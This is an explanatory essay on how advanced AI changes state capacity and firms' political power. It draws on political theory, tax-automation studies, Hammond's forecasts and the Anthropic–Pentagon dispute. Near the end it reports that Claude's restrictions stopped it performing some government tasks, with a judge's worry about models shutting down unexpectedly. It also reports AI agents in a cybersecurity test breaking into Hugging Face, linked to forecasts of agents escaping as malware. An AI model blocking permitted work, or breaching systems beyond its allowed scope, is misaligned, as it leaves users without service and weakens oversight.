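# How advanced AI affects state capacity and the political influence of technology firms

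## What a state is, what state capacity means, and how firms influence governments

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, above all to keep order, raise revenue and administer rules. Private firms have long contributed to it by lending to governments, building for them, running services under contract and paying taxes. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that can do much of the reading, writing, calculating and judging that officials now do, could change how hard the state's work is and how much of it the state does itself. Either change would alter what technology firms can gain from politics and how easily they can gain it. Most of the recent evidence comes from the United States, and some of it may not apply to countries with different election laws or without large AI firms of their own. The concepts come from an older and largely European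 debate about what states are.

### Four accounts of the state

Most later writers start from the definition that the German sociologist Max Weber gave in *Politics as a Vocation*, published in 1919. Weber defined a state as an organised community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory. Private force can still be legitimate if the state permits it, as when a security guard restrains a thief. A firm that owns weapons, or uses them on the state's orders, is therefore not a rival to the state unless it successfully claims the right to use them on its own authority. By this definition, a government can outsource a great deal of work and remain a state as long as it can withdraw its permission. Weber's definition does not settle whether a government can do so in practice once nobody but the contractor is able to do the work.

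Rulers gained their monopoly on force through war, according to the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). They needed loans and regular taxes to fight, and to collect the taxes they built offices, courts and police, which outlasted the wars. They also disarmed their rivals at home. The Tudors broke up the private armies of the great English lords and razed their fortresses, and Richelieu began the same work in France in the 1620s. Yet these rulers also relied on private power. They governed the countryside through local magnates who were not strictly officials, and they borrowed from financiers who also contracted to collect the taxes. By 1715 the French crown owed about 3 billion francs, some eighteen years of its revenue. In Tilly's account, private rivals are often partners whom the ruler still needs. Tilly warned that his essay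 contained few illustrations and hardly any evidence, so it is best treated as a pattern to look for.

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) based his theory of government on self-interest. Where roving bandits take whatever they find, people have little reason to produce anything. A bandit strong enough to hold a territory gains more by settling there, taking a regular share as tax and keeping other thieves out, because his victims then have a reason to work and invest. He will even pay for roads or courts if they raise the income he taxes. Olson called this stake in his subjects' prosperity an encompassing interest. His example was Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who fought bandits and whose subjects apparently much preferred him to them. On this view, a private rival competes for what the ruler takes, so the ruler has good reason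 to suppress it. The theory also implies that a firm charging for a single service has a narrower stake in the country than a ruler who taxes everything. Its main weakness is that it does not explain how one bandit became strong enough to shut out the others.

In the account that descends from the economist Ronald Coase, people could in principle resolve most conflicts by bargaining, but this is costly because the parties have to find each other, agree on terms, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When a factory's smoke reaches thousands of households, these costs may exceed anything the bargain could gain. A government can instead issue a rule and send the police to enforce it. Administration also costs money, and officials make mistakes, so one has to compare the costs of the alternatives for each task. Private suppliers are substitutes for government in this account,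 and the division of tasks between them shifts as costs change. AI would shift tasks towards private arrangements if it made contracts cheaper to negotiate and monitor, and towards government if it made administration cheaper.

Olson rejected this kind of account as history. In a population of a million, each person who contributes to public order bears the whole burden of doing so and receives about a millionth of the benefit. He added that no one had ever found a large society that obtained order by agreement. His objection is strong against a theory of how states begin, but much weaker against a theory of which tasks an existing state keeps for itself. Even in the second kind of theory, cost cannot decide everything, because a state that bought armed force or tax collection from the cheapest bidder and kept no control over it would be building up a rival. A state must perform or control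 certain tasks to remain a state. These *core state functions* are organised force, taxation, adjudication, and the making and enforcing of binding rules.

### The parts of state capacity

Political scientists use the term "state capacity" loosely. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) reviewed the competing definitions and reduced them to three parts. Coercive capacity is the ability to defend borders, contain armed threats and enforce the law. Fiscal capacity, which they call extractive, is the ability to raise revenue. This takes more than force, because a tax office must reach people, keep records on them and employ agents who do not steal the proceeds. Administrative capacity is the ability to make policy, deliver services and regulate commerce.

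These parts support one another. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) expresses the idea in a formula, with legal credibility as a fourth component:

S = f(C, F, A, L)

S stands for effective statehood, C for central control of force, F for fiscal capacity, A for administrative capability and L for the credibility of the law. S rises with each of the four. The function is also supermodular, which for a smooth function means that the cross-derivatives, such as ∂²S/∂C∂F, are zero or positive. An improvement in one component is therefore worth at least as much, and normally more, where the others are strong. For example, formal courts achieve little if nobody enforces their judgments. Supermodularity is an assumption of the model, though Hanson and Sigman found strong statistical links among their three parts of state capacity. If this assumption holds, it limits what AI can do for a weak state,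 since software that finds unpaid tax, for instance, raises no revenue where no one can collect it.

State capacity is different from the size of government. Francis Fukuyama, whom Hanson and Sigman cite, separates the scope of a state's activities from its strength in carrying them out. In his view, the United States attempts comparatively little but enforces its laws very well. A government's capacity therefore need not change when it cuts programmes or hires thousands of people.

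State capacity also differs from legitimacy, which is the acceptance of a government's right to rule. An unpopular government may still collect taxes efficiently. But the two affect each other, because people who accept a rule need less policing. Tilly preferred the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's definition of legitimacy as the probability that other authorities will back a given authority's decisions. If large firms count among those authorities, a government relies partly on their cooperation to make its decisions effective.

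In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished despotic from infrastructural power. *Despotic power* is the range of actions a ruling elite may take without routine negotiation with groups in society. *Infrastructural power* is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across its whole territory. A Roman emperor had a great deal of despotic power but, by modern standards, little infrastructural power. A modern democracy can tax wages at source, which no state could do before about 1850, but its leaders cannot seize an opponent's house on a whim. Mann classified states into four types, according to whether each kind of power was high or low.

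| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: roughly, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

State capacity is close to what Mann calls infrastructural power. Hanson and Sigman build on that half of his scheme and leave out despotic power because it concerns the type of regime. Two of Mann's points bear on AI. First, he wrote that the feudal state governed largely through infrastructure that magnates, clerics and towns provided by contract and controlled themselves. Heavy reliance on contractors for the means of governing therefore has a precedent in the weakest of his four types of state. Second, he observed that the techniques behind infrastructural power, such as literacy, coinage and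 fast communication, spread through whole societies rather than belonging to states, and that none of them necessarily shifts the balance between a government and the people it governs. AI looks like another such technique, since tax inspectors and tax evaders can both use it.

### How researchers measure capacity

Nobody can observe state capacity directly, because a state does not always use all it has. For this reason, Mark Dincecco's *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* calls capacity a "latent" feature that researchers must infer from visible signs. Hanson and Sigman estimated the hidden quantity that best accounts for 21 such signs together. Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023) publishes the resulting scores, which cover 1960 to 2015 and so cannot show any effects of recent AI.

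*Measures of state capacity* compares seven common measures and finds that they correlate highly but are not interchangeable. Replacing one with another can lead a researcher to a completely different statistical conclusion, because the measures differ greatly for particular countries. These differences depend on what each measure includes and on how much capacity the country has.

Some measures of state capacity are based on outcomes. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor et al.) describes work that infers coercive capacity from low violent crime and low spending on private security, administrative capacity from vaccination rates, and fiscal capacity from the share of people in formal employment. But outcomes have many causes, and a government that chooses not to act can look like one that is unable to. Low tax revenue, for example, may reflect a weak tax office or voters who prefer low taxes.

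Other researchers measure the state's inputs. Pavithra Suryanarayan, in *State capacity*, describes counts of local officials in Mexico, colonial India and the American South. She and Steven White also examined the quality of census data, and found that after the Civil War enumerators recorded the ages of white southerners less accurately in counties with larger Black populations. Coercion is especially hard to measure by inputs. Hanson and Sigman cite work by Fortin-Rittberger that found large armies were as common among states with low infrastructural capacity as among those with high capacity.

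AI will make both kinds of measure harder to interpret. If software replaces clerks, the number of officials falls even where the tax office has become better at its job. A vaccination rate doesn't show whether the government or a contractor ran the programme, or whether the government could continue it if the contractor left.

### The narrow corridor

Greater state capacity is not always good for the people who live under it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty depends on a contested balance between a strong state and a strong society. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) plots their argument on a graph, with the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical. The corridor, where the two are balanced, runs up the diagonal and widens as both powers grow.

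The book names its types of state after Hobbes's Leviathan. The Despotic Leviathan, such as China, is above the corridor and dominates its society. The Shackled Leviathan, such as the United Kingdom, stays inside the corridor, where state and society grow together and check each other. States below the corridor are too weak to protect anyone's liberty. They include the Absent Leviathan, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the Paper Leviathan, such as Colombia, which has a constitution and ministries but cannot enforce its authority. A rise in state capacity can therefore move a country into the corridor or out through the top, depending on where the country started and whether society's ability to check the state also rises.

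Acemoglu and Robinson did not plot actual countries in relation to the corridor. Songhori had four language models score twelve countries for each decade up to 2020, and most of the placements matched what the book would predict. However, the models placed Zambia inside the corridor, while Songhori had expected it to be a Paper Leviathan. The agreement is weak evidence because the models had probably learned from the same histories and expert ratings. On the state axis, changes in the models' scores for most countries had almost no correlation with changes in an expert index of the state's control over its territory, because that index is near its maximum for any consolidated state. Placing a country in relation to the corridor is still a matter of judgement.

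The plane also doesn't represent firms separately. A company strong enough to defy a government might count as part of a strong society, even though its strength doesn't necessarily protect anyone else.

### Instrumental and structural power

Mann thought that capitalist democracies were strong in relation to individuals but weak, by historical standards, in relation to dominant groups. Firms are prominent among those groups and influence governments through several channels.

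Firms lobby by trying to persuade legislators and officials directly, through meetings, draft amendments and formal comments on proposed rules. They also spend money on elections to influence who holds office. In the United States, much election money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Many other democracies cap campaign spending, which limits how much influence firms can gain this way. Firms also hire former officials for their contacts and knowledge of procedure, and people from industry take government posts and bring the industry's view of problems with them. Officials who hope for a job in an industry may treat it leniently while they are still in government.

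All of this is *instrumental power*, influence a firm gains through deliberate political action. The firm has to spend money or effort on it, and where disclosure laws exist, some of it leaves a public record.

A firm has *structural power* when a government depends on it for investment, services or taxes. The government will then consider how the firm might react to a decision, even if the firm never lobbies. In an early case from Tilly's history, rulers who borrowed and taxed to pay for wars acquired a lasting interest in the growth of private capital, without bankers having to ask for it. The extent of this power depends on each side's *outside option*, which is what it can still get if the bargain fails. A ministry with only one possible supplier is in a weak position, as is a supplier with only one possible customer.

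Technical expertise affects both state capacity and firms' influence on government. A company that sends engineers to explain a technology to a parliamentary committee is lobbying. If the responsible agency employs nobody who can tell whether the engineers are right, it depends on them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the developers of the most capable AI systems could have great influence over the political and regulatory system. It adds that regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's, need not involve corruption. The paper uses this to argue against a central government regulator for AI. The warning does not require that conclusion, since an agency with its own technical staff would be less exposed to capture.

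The distinction between the two kinds of power also affects how to interpret evidence, because a register of lobbyists records only instrumental power. A firm that spends little on lobbying may have no influence, or it may have so much structural power that it hardly needs to lobby. Each kind of power can also increase the other, as when a firm lobbies for a contract that then makes the government dependent on the firm. The firm's reward is often a *rent*, which is income above what it would earn under open competition.

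### Two scenarios

In one scenario, AI does the state's work, such as assessing taxes, deciding benefit claims, drafting regulations or directing police patrols, alongside officials or in their place. This may raise state capacity and lower costs. The effects depend largely on who controls the systems, because a ministry that runs its own software has a different bargaining position from one that rents it from a firm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues, following Tilly, that states became more responsive to citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets its labour from AI suppliers depends less on its citizens and more on those suppliers.

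In the other scenario, AI makes the state's work harder. People outside government use it to file false claims in bulk, forge evidence, hide income or swamp an agency with appeals. The *cost of governing* then rises, meaning that the state must spend more money, staff and time to achieve the same level of order, compliance and service. Such a state might turn to technology firms for its defences, or it might restrict them because it blames them for the problem. Either response would give the firms a reason to care who governs. Both scenarios can also happen at once. For example, a tax office may automate its audits while evaders use AI to hide income.

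## Three ways AI can take over a state function

If a tax office starts using AI to advise taxpayers, the possible arrangements differ in who controls the system and whom users can hold to account when its answer is wrong. Controlling the system means being able to inspect it, change it and keep it running if a supplier leaves.

With *in-house automation*, the state uses AI to do its work on systems it controls. A taxpayer who gets bad advice complains to the tax office, which can find the fault and correct it. With *contracting out*, the state pays a firm to perform the function with the firm's AI but remains formally responsible. The taxpayer still complains to the tax office, but the office may have to ask the firm what went wrong. With *private replacement*, people get from a firm what they used to get from the state, and the state's role shrinks. Someone who uses a commercial tax assistant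 instead of the public helpline can sue the company or switch to a rival, but no elected official is responsible for the service.

| | Who controls the system | Whom the user can hold to account | Likely effect on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In-house automation** | The state | The state | Can raise its capacity |
| **Contracting out** | A firm | The state | Raises output, may weaken its own ability |
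| **Private replacement** | A firm | The firm | Shrinks its role |

Control is a matter of degree. For example, a ministry may run a firm's model on its own computers but still need the firm for every update.

### In-house automation

The best evidence that a new tool can enlarge a state comes from the nineteenth-century United States. A government that posts officials far from the capital cannot easily see whether they work or steal. Between 1829 and 1838 the collector of the New York custom house took an estimated $1 million or more in bribes and embezzled funds. Department heads in Washington appointed people they trusted personally, but the shortage of such people limited how far the government could expand. In *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, Mastrorocco and Teso (2026) asked whether railways loosened this limit by making it quicker to check on distant offices.

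They digitised the federal staff lists that the government published every second year from 1817 to 1905, leaving out the Post Office. The civilian workforce on these lists grew from 917 people to 79,835, mostly after 1860. For each county and year they then estimated this equation:

y_ct = α_c + γ_t + β log(T_ct) + δ_t f(D_c) + θX_ct + ε_ct

Here y equals 1 if the federal government employed anyone in county c in year t, and 0 otherwise. T is the travel time to Washington. The terms α and γ account for permanent differences between counties and nationwide changes in each year. The term f(D) lets counties at different distances from Washington develop differently, X stands for the control variables, and ε is the error term. A negative β means that shorter travel times made the federal government more likely to employ someone in a county.

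Railways also bring trade, which gives a government more to tax, so Mastrorocco and Teso controlled for the track in each county and for how easily the county could trade with the rest of the country. Adams and Medina counties in Ohio illustrate the variation that remains. Neither gained any track between 1840 and 1860, and their access to markets improved almost equally. But in the 1840s, lines built elsewhere shortened the journey to Washington by 20 percent from Medina and only 4 percent from Adams.

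A fall of one standard deviation in (log) travel time raised the probability of a federal presence by about 10 percentage points, roughly a third of the average. The estimates imply that if travel times had stayed at their 1820 level, about 404 fewer counties (24 percent) would have had a federal office at the start of the twentieth century. Faster travel to New York, Chicago or six other large cities had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect economic growth.

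Several findings suggest that monitoring was the reason. Quicker travel increased the number of managers and clerks, whose work is hard to observe, but had no significant effect on manual and other non-clerical staff. It increased the presence of tax bureaus, where corruption is a constant temptation, but not significantly that of the War, Navy and Interior departments. Offices that were easier to reach from Washington also kept their managers and clerks longer and had fewer employees who shared a surname, a rough sign of family connections. Mastrorocco and Teso accept that quicker communication may also have helped by letting Washington solve local officials' problems for them. Under that explanation, decisions should have moved to the capital, but among counties with equally large federal workforces, those with a shorter journey to Washington were more likely to have their own manager.

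An earlier version of *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* also used the spread of the telegraph, but the published estimates use only railways. Any conclusion about AI drawn from either technology rests on analogy. Software that reads every file in every branch office could inspect branches far more thoroughly than an official travelling by train, and a ministry that can trust its branches can open more of them. But the ministry can also monitor a task without posting anyone nearby, so easier monitoring might instead lead to fewer officials. The presence of an official in a county is also only a crude measure of capacity, since it doesn't show how well the official did the job.

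Political leaders in Washington could also dismiss an official whom an inspector caught. Information is much less useful to an office that does not act on it, as a study of fake firms in an Indian state shows. Under a value-added tax, a firm owes tax on its sales minus a credit for the tax on its purchases. Fraudsters register firms that exist only on paper and issue invoices through them so that clients can claim credit for tax that nobody paid. Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, trained a machine-learning model on several years of tax returns to find such firms, and inspectors then visited the ones it flagged. To measure the effect, the researchers left a randomly chosen group of firms uninspected.

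The model was accurate both in simulation and in the field, but the inspections produced no significant increase in cancelled registrations or recovered tax. After studying how the department worked, Barwahwala and colleagues attributed this to selection bias and difficulty fitting the model into existing administrative systems.

An automatic rule did better in Delhi. From August 2021 India's online tax portal blocked firms from issuing credits if they had fallen two months behind on their own payments. Gupta, Velayudhan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Revenue Collection Capacity through Automation*, used earlier returns to identify the firms likely to be generating fake credits. These were about 0.3 percent of taxpayers but accounted for 60 percent of the excess credits. After the rule took effect, these firms became 3 percentage points more likely than similar ones to stop filing the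 return that issues credits, and the rate at which they stopped filing altogether doubled. Their clients paid 5 percent more tax over the next eight months with no fall in sales, which suggests that the rule did not reduce real business. Overall evasion fell by around 5 percent. The rule used no machine learning and was far cruder than the fake-firm model, but it needed no follow-up by officials.

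Officials can also know more than the software. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Senegal in which inspectors chose half of the year's tax audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm's audits were 18 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 89 percent less evasion. The algorithm was simple and used poor data, so this is weak evidence about what a current AI model would achieve with good records. The Indian result is harder to dismiss because the model there already gave correct answers, and a more accurate one would have met the same obstacle. An AI system that also prepared the cancellation order and followed up on the case might overcome that obstacle, but only if the department gave it the authority to do so.

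### Contracting out

A government that buys an AI service may get results sooner than one that builds its own, because the supplier already has the engineers and computers. But the government's own ability to do the work can decline even as output rises. Experienced staff retire or move on, nobody trains successors, and the agency's records and procedures end up inside the supplier's software. After some years, the agency may be unable to do the job itself or even judge whether the supplier does it well. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in regulation, where a government can order a firm to be transparent but have no way to check that it is.

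Samuel Hammond describes an extreme version of this in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of three essays published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. He forecasts that by the late 2030s the federal government will have handed so many administrative functions to private providers that it will be little more than a bundle of contracts, unable to build its own cloud computing even if it wanted to. He contrasts this with the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which he says the government carried out in-house. This overstates the difference, because DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb and Grumman built the lunar lander. But in both cases the government had its own engineers and officers who could specify the work and tell whether a contractor had done it. How much capacity a state has lost therefore depends less on the number of contracts than on whether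 any of its own employees still understand the work.

Having several suppliers also offers some protection. New York City's taxi regulator used to pay a single vendor $6 million a year to dispatch wheelchair-accessible taxis. According to *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines* (Hines, 2026), delivered to the city council, the regulator has since moved the work to several licensed apps, at no cost to the fund that paid the vendor. It still sets the service standards and audits performance. But taxi dispatch is easy to specify, and an agency that needs one of the most capable AI models can choose from only a handful of companies.

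### Private replacement

Hammond's main argument is that people will leave public services for private ones. It builds on the Coasean account of government and runs as follows:

1. AI sharply lowers the costs of bargaining, monitoring and enforcement. It also makes some harms cheap to commit, such as spying on neighbours or impersonating them, and so increases the demand for protection.
2. Private organisations take up AI faster than governments and face fewer legal limits on how they use it.
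3. They therefore come to offer better schooling, security, dispute resolution and product safety than the state does, often behind a gate that lets them exclude people.
4. Those who can afford the private service stop using the public one.
5. The functions they leave behind wither, and slower governments either fragment or retreat to a few core tasks.

Airports are his model of such a place. Travellers accept searches there that they would resent on the street, because they chose to fly and the operator can turn them away.

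The first step could as easily favour the state. Hammond cites Mastrorocco and Teso's research and concedes that AI might let regulators write and enforce much more detailed rules. He still expects the second step to weaken governments relative to private firms. For example, if AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the US Constitution would still protect suspects from having to incriminate themselves, while an employer could secretly run the test on a video of a job interview. US law already bars most employers from requiring such tests, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce the ban against hidden ones. His argument is plausible for covert surveillance but less so for schools or courts, whose legal duties don't stop them from buying better software. As for speed, Hammond's scenario assumes that the US government hardly changes, which he treats as the default. In the first of the essays,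 he considers the opposite danger, a state that uses AI to watch everyone.

Hammond's example is ride-hailing. Cities once regulated taxis through licences, and New York capped its yellow taxis at about 13,000 by fixing the supply of permits, called medallions. Apps such as Uber then matched riders with drivers directly and used ratings to enforce quality. According to Hammond, the taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. He wrote that governance of the market thereby passed from a public commission to competing private platforms.

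The data show a steep but smaller fall in taxis' share of trips. *New York Taxis Are Still Dominating Uber* (Farber, 2016) reported that the city's taxis made 11.1 million trips in April 2016, against 4.7 million for Uber and about 750,000 for Lyft, which gave taxis about two-thirds of the combined total. Apps passed half of all for-hire trips by 2017 and reached 74 percent by 2019, leaving taxis with about a quarter, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Number of Monthly Trips by for Hire Services, New York City*. For 2025, Hines counted more than 320 million trips, including 243 million by Uber and Lyft and 28 million by other for-hire cars. The remainder implies a taxi share of roughly 15 percent, and taxi trips had grown by 16 percent in a year.

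The evidence is weaker for Hammond's claims about governance. Uber and Lyft hold licences from the same commission that regulates taxis. The apps escaped the medallion cap for some years, but in 2018 the city limited the number of for-hire vehicles, and the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026) counted 103,618 licensed ones in good standing, slightly fewer than a year earlier. The city also sets minimum pay for app drivers, and in June 2025 the commission raised the rate per mile and adopted measures to protect drivers from company "lockouts". Another rule requires the companies to send a quarter of their trips in 2026 to electric or wheelchair-accessible cars. The platforms took over pricing, matching and much of the quality control. The commission lost control of the market for a time and then regained much of it, and it now oversees nearly 300,000 licensees with about 500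 staff.

The example therefore supports the first four steps of the argument better than the last. Riders left a regulated service for a better one, but government then regulated the new suppliers too. This was easier because the cars were on the city's streets, where inspectors could find them. A city would have less control over an online tutor or arbitrator based abroad.

Hammond also dated his forecasts, and the first period, 2024 to 2027, has a year left. He expected AI agents to escape onto the internet as intelligent malware. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to an August investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That comes close to his forecast, although the agents attacked particular targets instead of spreading from machine to machine like the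 1988 worm he had in mind. He also expected science to accelerate. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports that 637 British and American scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average.

Hammond's other predictions look weaker. He compared AI's effect on business to the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s, but one of the more exposed occupations has shrunk only modestly so far. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3 percent below its 2023 peak. Hammond also predicted a global rush to nationalise computing infrastructure, but The Next Web reported the same month that five American companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, largely on data centres. His predictions about the technology have thus been fairly good, but he has done poorly on who would own it.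 None of this tests his central claim about government, because he expected most of the decline of public agencies to come after 2031.

### Hurricane forecasts and AI prescriptions

In one of those later forecasts, Hammond expected private sensors and satellites to displace much of the value of the US National Weather Service in the early 2030s, and private warning systems to grow up alongside it. So far the agency has instead adopted private technology. Its National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks one from Google DeepMind among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model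 predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent five days ahead.

Google controls the model, but the center decides what to publish, and people on the coast hold the government responsible for the warning. The state function here is issuing that warning, and the government still does this. Forecasters already compared several models before they had this one, so if Google withdrew it, they would lose roughly a day's worth of accuracy and carry on. The government would become dependent on Google if it stopped maintaining its own models because Google's was better, or if officials simply passed on the model's output. The 30 percent gap creates pressure toward dependence, because each time a forecaster overrules the model and does worse, the forecaster's job becomes harder to justify.

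On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

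In Utah, AI took over work that belonged to doctors, most of whom do not work for the state, so the case only resembles private replacement. Utah still decides who may prescribe, but its method has changed. A state normally licenses a doctor once, based on training and examinations. Here, Utah granted permission in stages that depend on a growing record of decisions, which someone must be able to judge. If the state relies on the company's own account of how the system performs, part of the licensing function will have passed to the company, even though Utah still issues the permission. If the state employs people who can check the results, it will have learned to regulate something new. For now, the tools used in Florida's storm warnings and Utah's clinics have changed, but the same public bodies still have authority over them.

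### Authority and competence

A more basic objection to Hammond is that force, adjudication and taxation require authority as well as competence. However well a company's AI calculates what someone owes, the bill is a tax only if a government has imposed it. Engin and colleagues argue more generally that governing takes both the ability to act and the legitimacy to do so, and that a human being must remain answerable for some decisions, which they call the "Non-Delegable Core". They leave open how capable AI may become, but even a perfect automated judge would need to belong to a structure in which someone answers for its verdicts.

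Hammond can reply that a state function can shrink without the state losing authority. When two companies send their disputes to an AI arbitrator, the courts keep all their powers but hear fewer cases. If enough others do the same, and overloaded courts give them good reason to, judges will decide few commercial cases. The reply holds for adjudication up to a point, though a winner whose opponent refuses to pay still needs a court to enforce the award. It also holds for some policing, since a neighbourhood may hire guards and drones with the state's permission, as Weber's definition allows.

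Taxation is different because private replacement depends on users who prefer the private service. People can evade a tax or move abroad, but they cannot take their obligation to a competitor. The same is true of a criminal sentence. In these cases the objection holds, and step four of Hammond's argument does not apply.

Keeping sole authority to tax, judge and fight does not protect a state against contracting out, because a firm can still supply the system that selects the audits, drafts the rulings or picks the targets. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models arose under such an arrangement. Nobody questioned the government's right to use force, but it wanted to do so with a tool it did not control.

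## How a state's dependence on AI suppliers gives them political power

A government can keep all its legal authority and still have to bargain for the means of using it. The argument that this gives AI suppliers political power runs as follows:

1. The state relies on a firm to perform a function.
2. Replacing the firm would be costly.
3. The firm knows this.
4. The firm can therefore obtain a better price, better contract terms or more favourable policies than it could if the state were free to leave.

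This is structural power, and a numerical example shows how much of it each side's outside option gives the firm.

### What dependence costs

Suppose that a function is worth 100 to the state and costs a firm 20 to supply, so that a deal creates a gain of 80. Assume that each side insists on at least the value of its outside option and that they split the rest equally. If the firm has no other use for its capacity, the price is

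p = c + ½(V − c − d)

where V is the value of the function to the state, c is the firm's cost and d is the state's outside option.

If a rival could supply a version worth 70 at the same cost of 20, and competition forced it to charge only that cost, the state could gain 50 without the firm. Dealing with the firm adds 30 to this, of which the firm gets half, so its price is its cost plus 15, or 35. If changing suppliers would also cost the state 40 for retraining staff, rewriting software and repeating security checks, the rival's offer would be worth only 10 to the state, and the firm's price would rise to 55. With no alternative at all, the price would be 60.

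| The state's alternative | Outside option | Price | State's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's version, free to adopt | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| The same version, with a switching cost of 40 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| None | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The state never pays the switching cost of 40, because it stays with the firm, but that cost still raises the price by 20. A rival that is this hard to switch to is almost no use to the state.

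A supplier can take its gain as policy instead of money. If it could charge the state 55, it might charge 35 and ask for a rule worth 20 to it, such as an exemption from an audit. Officials will prefer this to paying 55 if the rule costs the state less than 20, or if the cost falls on the public and not on the ministry's budget. Such a concession is harder to spot than a high price. A supplier can also seek limits on how the state uses its product, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

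The example so far assumes an equal split and leaves out threats, though a state can do more to a firm than stop buying from it. If the state could impose a loss of 30 on a firm that refused its terms, the price in the middle row of the table would fall from 55 to 40, even if the state never carried out the threat.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models. The fullest account of its dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,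 in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months, gave it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic didn't agree within three days, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might make it supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry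 in the national defence. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. The threats were still consistent as bargaining moves, because each gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing.

After Amodei refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that needed time up to six months. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. The following week he formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a label more typically given to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

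The department argued that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, so a contractor that adds its own restrictions gains an unelected say in military decisions. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said Anthropic had proposed in one meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had asked another contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Another worry was that a model trained to refuse some requests might refuse one during a battle.

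Anthropic argued that it knew what its product could safely do. It said that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Before the designation, it told the department that it had no objection to the operation, and it repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with the model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

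Democratic control is a good reason for a government to reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but a much weaker reason to stop the supplier from selling to others, which the department also wanted to do.

### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and the cases went to different courts. On 27 August Lin struck down the first designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers, but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government in public. Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. The day after the designation became final, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage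 its own product.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

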